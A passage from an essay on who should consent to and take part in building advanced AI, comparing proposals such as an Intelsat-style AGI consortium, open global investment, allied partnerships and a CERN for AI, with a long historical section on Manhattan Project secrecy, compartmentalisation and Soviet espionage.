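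Part of this loss was a choice, because only retaliation has to happen within minutes, as van Buuren points out. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe, enough time for Congress to meet. But van Buuren agrees with Scarry that nobody can withdraw consent once the missiles are in the air.

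Congress has not formally declared war since the bomb was invented, and Scarry blames the bomb for this too. This is less convincing, because the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam with conventional weapons and Congress had time to vote. *Bomb Control*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that she gives little credit to the scientists and officials who have worked for arms control since 1946. Her account of soldiers is more useful for other technologies, because a programme that needs only a few specialists and machines does not have to keep the support of a large number of willing people.

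### Whether participation improves decisions

Outsiders may notice errors that insiders miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this argument to AGI in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). A company that trains AGI in secret leaves only a few experts in a position to notice that it is unsafe, which makes it more likely that people will lose control of the system. (He also fears that secrecy would concentrate power.)

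If each expert who examines a system has an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular hidden flaw, 20 experts have an 18% chance of finding it between them, and 500 have a 99% chance. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, but there one actor is enough to cause harm, whereas here one perceptive critic is enough to prevent it. The numbers are invented, and experts with the same training would miss the same flaws. This is a reason to include critics from outside the programme, who are less likely to share its assumptions or depend on it for a salary.

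More critics also produce more false alarms. If each of the 500 had a 1% chance of condemning a safe system, at least one almost certainly would. Each critic should therefore be able to raise objections but not to stop the work alone. On some subjects, the review itself would spread the danger, because asking hundreds of biologists to check the design of a lethal virus would teach them how to make it.

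Dahl gives the example of the United States putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile during the Cold War. Many critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture, the Pentagon was proposing that both sides return to single warheads. The critics had relied more on common sense than on secret information. They spoke up in time, but nobody acted on their warning, so the example also shows that a chance to object achieves little without some influence over the decision.

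Consulted parties may also comply more readily. In the model used earlier, a closed group with a 24-month lead scores 6.6, which is an acceptance of 0.3 multiplied by the 22 months left after deciding. If the group spent 4 more months consulting others, it would match that score once acceptance rose to about 0.37 (6.6 / 18). With a lead of only 9 months, acceptance would have to reach 0.7. Consultation is therefore easily worth the delay when the lead is long and the programme needs other people's help, but rarely when neither is true.

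The AI industry depends on such help. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, notes in the online magazine Persuasion that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. To deny chips to its rivals, an American programme would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate. They might cooperate because they had helped to write the rules, or merely because they relied on American protection, so their cooperation alone would not prove that consultation works. Similarly, Scarry's deserters show that people may refuse to carry out a policy they don't support, but not that consulting them beforehand would have won their support.

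Openness about intentions might also calm rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step that it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That November, it wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A laboratory that knew its rivals had paused too would have less reason to hurry.

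But promises are easy to make, so a rival will believe only what it can check. It may fear domination as well as accidents, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. Proof that a project is safe does not reassure a rival about how its owner will use it. Nuclear states also have a reason to stay vague about their intentions, because a government that admits it would never use its weapons loses their deterrent effect. Openness calms rivals best when a programme's aims are harmless and inspectors can confirm it, but it would confirm rivals' fears if the aims were hostile.

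### Who now asks for consent

The best-known demand for public consent to advanced AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists in the field agree that the work will be safe and that people will stay in control of the result, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that technology companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

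Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. The institute's website has since shown 71,390 signatures.

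The two conditions follow Dahl's distinction closely. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence can be safe, and the public would judge whether to accept it. But the statement does not specify which public it means, how large a majority would be enough, or who would measure public support. If the public of one country were enough, most of the people at risk would still have no say.

The statement also requires consent for building superintelligence but not for the ban. A ban would affect people with diseases that superintelligence might cure, so the all-affected principle would give them a say in that decision too. Defenders of the statement can reply that a later vote could reverse a ban but not an extinction. This is a good reason to make the ban the default, provided that the world could meet the conditions for lifting it.

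Other campaigners want governments to decide by treaty. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then negotiate an international agreement that commits each member to stop development on its own territory. Members would watch for violations by tracking chips and using satellite images of data centres, and would respond to projects in non-member states with measures such as export controls and sanctions. He reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers support binding limits, up to a ban. Such a treaty would include many more governments than an American project does, but its members would still impose their rule on states that never signed it. Miotti also warns that within a few years more efficient methods may make superintelligence projects too small to detect, so governments may have little time to negotiate.

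OpenAI has also called for the public to decide, though in vaguer terms. Its founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. They wrote that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Altman added that society would have to decide soon, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

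The 2026 statement is more definite than the 2023 one about what the public should decide, but it still proposes no procedure for deciding it. It is far more specific about what companies should do. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing sufficient safeguards. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If developers write these standards before anyone has designed a way to consult the public, they will have settled much of what the public was meant to decide.

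### Ignorance, unrepresentative states and staged consultation

The public may lack the time or knowledge to decide well. Even Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In a 2004 poll, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons. A decade later, Harvard Magazine put the true number at 7,700.

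Secrecy causes some of the public's ignorance. According to van Buuren, the US government takes 57 years on average to declassify nuclear documents, and officials have denied accidents and greatly understated costs. It is unreasonable to deny citizens a say because they lack facts that the government hides from them. The lack of time is a more serious problem, but it applies mainly to emergencies. Voters can decide beforehand what risks they will accept and leave urgent decisions to officials, whom they would normally hold to account afterwards. If a technology could destroy the state, voters may never get that chance, so nearly all of their control has to come before the decision.

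Governments may also fail to represent their people, which is why Allen Buchanan and Keohane reject the consent of all states as a test of legitimacy. The right to take part belongs to a dictator's subjects, not the dictator. This objection weakens the practical arguments less, because a dictatorship can still comply with a treaty it helped to write and has less reason to attack a project it can inspect. Including such a state may be sensible even though it does little to satisfy the all-affected principle. Some of its people might take part by other routes, such as the citizens' assemblies discussed later.

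A consultation can also be only for show. A programme might ask the public only after it has built its data centres and hired its staff, offer a choice between versions of the same plan, or withhold the evidence against it. Van Buuren cites research which found that military, scientific and intelligence officials had kept nuclear information secret partly to manufacture public approval. Approval won this way might raise compliance for a while, but it gives the programme no more right to decide. Outsiders can test a consultation by asking what the programme would do if the public said no. The Statement on Superintelligence is clear that the ban would stay in place without public support. OpenAI has said that society must answer, but has not said what it would do if the answer were to stop.

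## The case for starting with a few partners and widening later

Staged inclusion begins with a few partners and admits others by rules fixed in advance. Its advocates hope to keep most of a small group's speed and gain much of a large group's legitimacy. In the earlier calculation with a 24-month lead, a closed group that handed over to a club of states did better than either would have done alone. The most useful precedent is the satellite consortium Intelsat.

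### How Intelsat widened

Intelsat was a treaty organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. Its member countries held shares and earned a return on them. Bostrom writes that the United States dominated it at first and other countries gradually gained more power.

Some of Intelsat's terms made a quick start easier. Votes were roughly proportional to investment and use, so a country that paid for much of the network did not have to fear being outvoted by small investors. Intelsat also contracted out work to companies. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill cites Intelsat as an example of a smaller group reaching agreement faster.

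Other terms gave smaller members a way to gain influence. Votes depended partly on use, so a country could gain more by using the satellites more. One of the two governing chambers gave every country one vote, regardless of how much it had invested, and some decisions required a supermajority.

Even so, Intelsat never included every country. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries developed a rival, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national or regional satellites. Rival satellite networks can coexist without much harm, but a second AGI project would put the first back in a race.

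The founders of a communications network also have a reason to admit other countries, because the network becomes more useful to each member as more countries join and people have more places to call. The founders of an AGI project would lack this reason, since superintelligence might be worth most to a country that shared it with nobody. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant founder will share power when sharing is profitable, but weak evidence that it will do so when military supremacy is at stake.

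### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill wants nine countries to found an organisation that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, which is also important to that supply, to make China more likely to join. China would not be a founder either, because he presumes the United States would refuse, but it could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules.

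Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill concedes that the extra spending would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that for the ability to stop and start.

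The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing", which have verifiably not trained large models without permission or attacked members, would receive 10%. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries would vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

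Under these numbers, latecomers would have very little power. The founders together hold 67%, and everyone else holds 33%, just under the third needed to block a decision. If votes follow those shares, the founders could take any major decision against the wishes of every other country, and latecomers' votes would affect the outcome only when the founders disagreed.

The founders could restrain one another more effectively. At least six of the nine would have to consent to a major decision, so any four could stop the United States. However, MacAskill leaves this requirement out of the draft treaty in his appendix. Without it, the United States would need only about 15% of the votes from other members. It might need none if companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were not counted, because it would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

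MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project after building AGI. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

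Countries that neither join nor train large models would receive profits, limited access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that fell out of good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade. Deciding a country's standing would require a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not punish a country on its own.

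MacAskill holds his view tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong. He calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one nation from deciding everything. He worries most that the arrangement would be very unusual, that its bureaucracy might make worse decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

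### Investors instead of member states

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, in which AGI companies sell shares around the world, would not need an international organisation. Even governments that are rivals of the host country could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The host government would regulate the companies and could halt unsafe development, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

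The model could start almost at once because it resembles the present industry. It relies on existing company law and private money, whereas a treaty organisation would need new institutions and a great deal of government funding. Bostrom expects powerful investors at home and abroad to defend the companies against seizure because their own money would be at risk. A later treaty could strengthen the investors' protection.

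However, the companies would remain subject to the host government. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict foreign sales of the most capable systems for security reasons, and that rivals who feared this might build their own even if they held shares. He also accepts that other countries might see a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a foreign corporation. They might also prefer it because the host country would collect most of the tax on a company's profits.

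### An American-led partnership

Allies would have a smaller formal role in Belfield's (2024) plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. Belfield considers consensus and several kinds of voting, but thinks they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely decide after notifying or consulting the others.

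The allies' real influence would come from their ability to leave. They could take money, energy, skilled staff and parts of the chip supply chain with them, so the project would have to act in ways that most of them could tolerate. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers by how much they pay. A country's tier affects its access to the technology and its place in the queue for aircraft. The comparison does little to support the claim that the project would be fast, since the F-35 programme is, as he notes, notorious for delays and cost overruns.

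The partnership would grow in steps. Buyers have already reserved the current generation of chips, so it would first order next-generation chips and use them to train a pilot model. If that went well, the partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger computing cluster. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, which would draw the remaining private and national projects into it. The partnership would thus widen mostly by absorbing competitors. Adversaries such as China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage.

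Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### Two versions of a CERN for AI

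Other proposals take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members pay jointly for machines that few could afford alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution without the United States. Its founders would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each member government would appoint a representative to the board. Votes would be weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A director would run the institution from day to day.

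Petropoulos and colleagues set out more detailed rules for newcomers than the other proposals do. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Applicants would have to meet criteria set beforehand, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Petropoulos and colleagues also want a plan that specifies which advances in AI would trigger new checks on the institution's leaders.

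Such a project would probably not lead the field. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, while Belfield expects a leading computing cluster to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Juijn and colleagues would fund 3 to 10 research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. If one programme succeeded, other developers might copy its approach, but membership in the project would give Europeans no vote on what those developers built in the meantime.

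In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a more ambitious project, in which a small but growing coalition of companies and countries would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. The partners would first design chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by states, because whatever they achieved would otherwise probably be stolen. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable systems before combining their computing power and their secret methods for improving AI. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, partly by giving people around the world access to the AI.

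Brundage wants to keep the technology in one project but share decisions about it more widely. Governments and the public would help set the AI's rules of behaviour and decide how much risk to accept, such as whether the next advance is worth a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from a wider range of people. He suggests leaving some decisions to randomly selected people, because a member with a secret project of its own could use its vote to slow the others down. He has not settled which decisions would need consensus, how to handle military uses or how to commercialise the results.

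| Proposal | Who decides | Who benefits | How soon it could start | How outsiders join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | The United States on ordinary matters; two-thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | Shareholders, and countries in good standing | After a small coalition reaches a deal with the United States | Buy shares and accept the rules |
| Bostrom's Open Global Investment | Companies and their voting shareholders, under the host government's rules | Shareholders, and governments that tax the profits | Almost at once, from existing companies | Buy shares |
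| Belfield's allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | The United States first, then its partners | After an agreement and delivery of the next generation of chips | Allies contribute resources; adversaries may only inspect |
| Petropoulos and colleagues' CERN for AI | Member governments, with votes partly weighted by investment | Members, according to their tier | Once members agree on funding, using an existing EU legal form | Pay and meet criteria for full or partial membership |
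| Brundage's CERN for AI | Governments and the public on major questions; voting rules undecided | Everyone, through access to the AI or its results | Security research could start before the rest | Join a growing coalition; terms undecided |

### Whether founders would give up control

Founders who promise to share power later may change their minds once they have an advantage. In the earlier calculation, the handover scored 12 and the club alone 10.8. Suppose founders who break their promise carry on as a closed group and score 6.6. Starting closed then beats starting as a club only if the chance that they keep the promise is above 78% ((10.8 − 6.6) / (12 − 6.6)). The inputs are invented, but starting closed gains only four months of early work, so the promise has to be fairly reliable to justify the risk.

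Latecomers may also resent rules they had no part in writing. Even if the founders are certain to hand over, staging beats the club only if acceptance after the handover exceeds about 0.53, which is (10.8 − 1.2) / 18. A broken promise would do less harm under MacAskill's plan, because its nine founders already form a club, and more than one government would still take part in decisions if they admitted nobody else.

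The timing of his plan is a more serious weakness. Members would replace the interim founding treaty within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The negotiations could therefore take place after the United States had gained an enormous advantage, leaving the other members little to bargain with. Changes to the treaty need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any reduction of its own share, and the talks could fail despite the deadline.

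Advocates can reply that admission rules fixed in advance would prevent some of this. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members need a two-thirds vote to exclude an applicant who is willing to pay and obey the rules, so the United States cannot keep one out alone. But the founders would keep control, since they would still hold 67% after selling every available share. A stronger treaty would also reduce the founders' share automatically, for example each time the project's models passed a capability threshold. The advance triggers that Petropoulos and colleagues want could do this, provided that the founders could not suspend them.

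Partners could also demand safeguards while they still have something the founders need. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill therefore wants other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. Belfield agrees that the coalition would have some leverage but doubts that Asian allies who rely on American protection could sustain such a threat. Kill switches would preserve some of this leverage after the project starts. They could stop the project's computers but could not make a founder give up its votes or prevent it from building new data centres.

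### Profits and risks

Sharing the profits with other countries would not give them a say over the risks. In MacAskill's plan, half of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing is divided equally among them. If about 200 countries qualified, each would receive 0.025% of the equity from that half, plus an amount based on its population. A catastrophe could kill these countries' people just as easily as Americans. Their equity would also be worthless in the case that most concerned them, the destruction of civilisation.

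Weighting votes by investment may make this problem worse. The members who invest most have the most to gain if the project goes ahead, and they would have the most votes on whether it should. A poor country with no shares might prefer to wait for better safety tests, but it could not vote for a delay. Brundage argues that people exposed to the dangers of AI deserve to benefit from it as compensation. Compensation is better than nothing, but it does not give people a say in whether to accept the risk.

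Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, then let those people decide how to vote. This would help if someone bought enough shares to affect the outcome. Even without a vote, a country that expects income from the project has less reason to sabotage it or start its own. Profit-sharing may therefore improve compliance even if it gives the project no more right to impose a risk.

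Intelsat's structure suggests a way to separate decisions about money from decisions about risk. Investors could control budgets, contracts and the division of profits, while a second chamber with one vote per country approved the highest level of risk the project could accept. The chamber would need to meet only for a few large decisions, so it need not slow daily work. Some of the governments voting in it would still not represent their people, and the United States might refuse to join a project that the chamber could stop.

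### How the coalition would look from China

To China, a coalition of democracies might look much like an American project with extra funding. MacAskill would invite China to join, but only after the founders had divided most of the votes among themselves. If China refused to stop training large models, it would lose all AI-related trade with members. He warns that such a project is less likely to include China than a UN-run one, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. Belfield would exclude China entirely. The reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues implies that China would have a motive to sabotage either project if it expected the coalition to gain lasting dominance.

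Belfield argues that a coalition would still frighten its rivals less than the United States acting alone. An American president would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack if allies and companies had to go along with it. The partners would also have to tell one another when each training run would start, how much computing power it would use and what the safety tests found. They could show China an edited version of these records and let its inspectors verify some of them. This would help reassure China that the coalition was not secretly preparing an attack, but it would do much less to ease China's fears of a coalition that openly intended to stay ahead.

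Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects in return for membership of a joint organisation of governments than for shares in an American company, though he considers such a bargain unlikely at present. The founding members could make the offer more credible by giving China some power that it would keep if relations deteriorated. Under Bostrom's scheme of signed messages, for example, China could be one of several countries able to shut down the data centres together. This would give China a say in decisions about the danger as well as a share of the profits, but the founding members would have to trust China with that power before they knew whether it would stop its own programme.

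## Does limiting membership make a programme faster?

Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission both took the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, largely because it produced an atomic bomb so quickly. Its speed does not clearly show that limiting membership saves time. A handful of American officials controlled the project, but it employed about 130,000 people at its peak and depended on ideas and scientists from abroad. It also had a great deal of money and the pressure of a war, which would probably have sped up a project with more members too.

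### Four years from report to test

The British government set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940 to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible, and the committee's draft report reached Washington in July 1941. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Energy Department, the committee thought that ten kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Two American reviews, in May and July 1941, had been less optimistic, and the May review expected no bomb before 1945.

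Officials acted on the British forecast, although the American one was right about the date. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt in October 1941, and Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942. The army set up its Manhattan District that August. The first test, codenamed Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, two years and eleven months later. The work took four years from the MAUD report, twice as long as the committee had predicted.

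The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, and more than 90% went on factories and the material for the bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. Spending on this scale let the project try several methods at once instead of waiting to see which was best. In the first half of 1942, its teams were working on three ways to separate uranium-235 and also on plutonium, an alternative bomb material.

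A small group of officials had run the uranium work before 1942 as well, when Fermi waited months for $6,000. Gosling writes that by spring 1942 the work had gone from having too little money and no deadlines to having a clear goal, plenty of money and too little time. Limited membership can't explain why the work sped up, because membership was limited in both periods.

Keeping the Manhattan Project secret from Congress, however, probably saved time. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the project's leaders worried less about the Germans finding out than about Congress, which could cut the funding or force a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to do both unless the War Department told him what the money was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way. Congress might still have funded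 the project after an open debate, but the debate would have taken time and revealed a great deal to the enemy.

### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from 1942, was the only person who knew all of it, according to the Nuclear Museum. He compartmentalised the work so strictly that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, his security chief, Major John Lansdale, had officers around the country report directly to Lansdale instead of to their own commanders.

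Groves's superiors left him alone. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled no pressure from the White House or the War Department, because everyone there knew the job was big and would take time. He could therefore settle most questions quickly on his own, so what James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock call the decision cost was very low.

Groves claimed in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that compartmentalisation made the Manhattan Project more efficient as well as more secure, because it kept people working on their own tasks. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg presents him as a manager who understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components. Most of the money went on factories, and a chemist who spent an afternoon discussing bomb physics might well have been neglecting a plant that everyone else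 was waiting for.

This reasoning did not work as well at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Nobody had designed one before, so it was hard to say in advance who needed to know what. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, accepted tight controls on outside contact in return for free communication inside. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the rules he had set by June 1943 let staff read secret documents that would help them work more effectively, and a weekly colloquium brought the scientists together to discuss technical problems.

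Groves complained that the colloquium revealed too much about the whole project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos needed this information. Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's rules as a middle ground between the full exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling" compartmentalisation.

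An episode at Los Alamos suggests how much the secrecy could slow the work. The army had assigned young soldiers to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. The physicist Richard Feynman, who supervised them, got special permission to explain. *Scientists in uniform*, a history of the soldiers' unit, quotes him on the "complete transformation" that followed. The soldiers invented better methods and worked at night. This is one man's recollection, and Feynman stresses in *Los Alamos From Below* that he was a junior figure who made no big decisions. But the example is useful because the staff and machines were the same before and after he explained the work.

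### Szilard's complaint

In February 1944 Leo Szilard, then at the project's Chicago laboratory, set out the case against compartmentalisation in his notes *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944). He dates the trouble to autumn 1940, two years before Groves arrived. At Columbia University, Szilard and Fermi were then studying how uranium splits, while the chemist Harold Urey was working on separating uranium-235. Officials stopped the two groups from exchanging views freely. As a result, Szilard says, nobody at Columbia combined the two subjects and realised that separated uranium-235 would make a small bomb. British physicists realised it because they could discuss both subjects with one another, and the US government learned it from them in mid-1941.

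This is the most serious delay on his list, because officials would not pay for a large programme until they believed a bomb was possible. But the time lost may have been short. The refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the size of a bomb in Britain in March 1940, and the MAUD report took another 16 months. If Americans had made the same calculation in late 1940 and taken as long to follow it up, they would have finished in early 1942, after Roosevelt had approved the work.

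Szilard also blames compartmentalisation for a six-month delay in recognising how important it was to purify plutonium. Officials had ordered him in January 1942 to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who did not have clearance. He adds that in 1941 he could have introduced a better way of making uranium metal, but he didn't know that Urey's team had the necessary compound, so he could do nothing until mid-1942.

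Szilard also gives the example of plutonium reactors in the Pacific Northwest, which stood ten miles apart. A contractor would ask the Chicago scientists for a safe distance without involving them in the rest of the design. They would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. Szilard says they would have given a very different answer if they had been able to weigh safety against labour, materials and time.

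Some of the delays he lists came from ignoring scientists rather than from keeping secrets from them. The army took four months to accept that an engineering firm could not do its job, although almost every scientist who knew the firm's staff had expected this. Moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee delayed the work by another five months.

The clearest case of limited membership wasting time came in June 1940. A committee of scientists that Urey had assembled to advise the government recommended spending about half a million dollars on a chain-reaction experiment. Officials dissolved the committee after one meeting because they feared Congress might criticise the inclusion of members who had only recently become American citizens. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist, then withdrew from the uranium work for about six months. He later led the design of the water-cooled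 reactors that made the Manhattan Project's plutonium.

Adding all these months together would overstate the total delay, because several of the delays overlapped and a late result delays a bomb only if everything else is ready. Szilard concedes that the most important loss, the inventions people failed to make because they lacked information, is impossible to measure.

Szilard and Groves were both biased witnesses. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves disliked Szilard at once and in October 1942 drafted a letter proposing to intern him as an "enemy alien". Szilard thought scientists should run the project. He was willing to support secrecy, though, and in 1939 had urged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to delay publishing results on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie refused. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how formal government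 secrecy soon replaced the scientists' voluntary censorship.

His forecasts were poor. He gave the water-cooled reactors and one of the main uranium plants roughly even chances of working, and both worked. He feared that Germany might use an atomic bomb first, but Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning. His reports of particular orders are more trustworthy, because he had witnessed many of the orders and was writing for an official who could check his account. The scientists therefore probably lost some months of research to compartmentalisation, but it is much less certain that this delayed the bomb.

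### Britain and the Quebec Agreement

Britain's contribution by the end of the war went beyond the MAUD report, although its cooperation with the United States broke down for a time. In 1941 Britain was ahead in theoretical work, and in October Roosevelt told Bush to draft a letter proposing an approach to the British government. British leaders were slow to accept a joint project, and within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. In late 1942 and early 1943 American officials cut back the exchange of information, partly because they suspected that Britain wanted it for commercial use after the war.

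The break does not seem to have slowed the Americans much. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, and the du Pont company chose a reactor design in February 1943. Britain did not have the resources to build the necessary factories while fighting for its survival. The United States had needed British ideas in 1941, but by early 1943 it could continue without them. Excluding a partner may therefore delay a programme much more while the main ideas are still missing than after construction has begun.

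Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their resources, never use the bomb against each other, and obtain each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving information to a third country. The United States also gained a veto over British commercial use of nuclear energy after the war. British scientists then went to every Manhattan Project facility, with 19 going to Los Alamos.

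Roosevelt kept the membership small. Although Canada was hosting the conference and contributing to the project, he vetoed a proposal to include its prime minister, Mackenzie King, in all the discussions. He feared that every Allied nation would then demand a seat. Even in this small group, Britain's veto created some work. Wellerstein notes that when the Americans wanted to publish the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, in August 1945, they needed the consent of British representatives who strongly resisted. The report still appeared on 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

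### How long secrecy preserved the lead

The British delegation to Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy, he began passing on British atomic research soon after approaching Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In January 1950 he confessed to passing on weapon designs from Los Alamos, according to an account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Szilard wrote in 1944 that no scientist in history had betrayed his government in wartime, but Fuchs had by then been doing so for about two years.

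The partnership that had helped start the American programme also gave a spy access to it. But excluding the British would not have kept the secret. Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, was spying independently and supplied data that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had provided. Officials also dismissed several employees of the Chicago laboratory on suspicion of passing secrets to Soviet agents. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* adds that the Soviet spy ring learned of the project before the FBI did.

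Groves's rules had kept the central secrets within a fairly small group. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in 1950 that about 150 people in the country would know how to make the bomb. Fuchs "knew all about it", Dean said in an interview reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Compartmentalisation gave little protection against a spy inside that group. The open meetings at Los Alamos may have given Fuchs and Hall more to pass on, but anyone working on the design would have known a great deal even under stricter rules.

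Some outsiders learned of secret work without the help of spies. In early 1945 seven Indian scientists visiting the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors insisted they had worked out the plant's purpose themselves, as any technical person might have.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. Dean thought that Fuchs sped up the Soviet work by one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years for all the spies together. If espionage saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, the American lead would have lasted 4.6 to 6.1 years without it, and espionage shortened that lead by between a ninth and a third.

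By the same estimates, the Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and August 1951 without the spies. This fits a 1946 American intelligence forecast of a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

Some people doubted that Fuchs had helped so much. Time's *Problem in Security*, published about a year after he went to prison, argued that such abstract knowledge is hard to pass on even from one qualified scientist to another. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had been the basis of the Soviet success. This angered the Soviet scientists, who published the secret record in reply. They admitted that the stolen information had helped them avoid false trails but said that it left many questions they had to answer for themselves.

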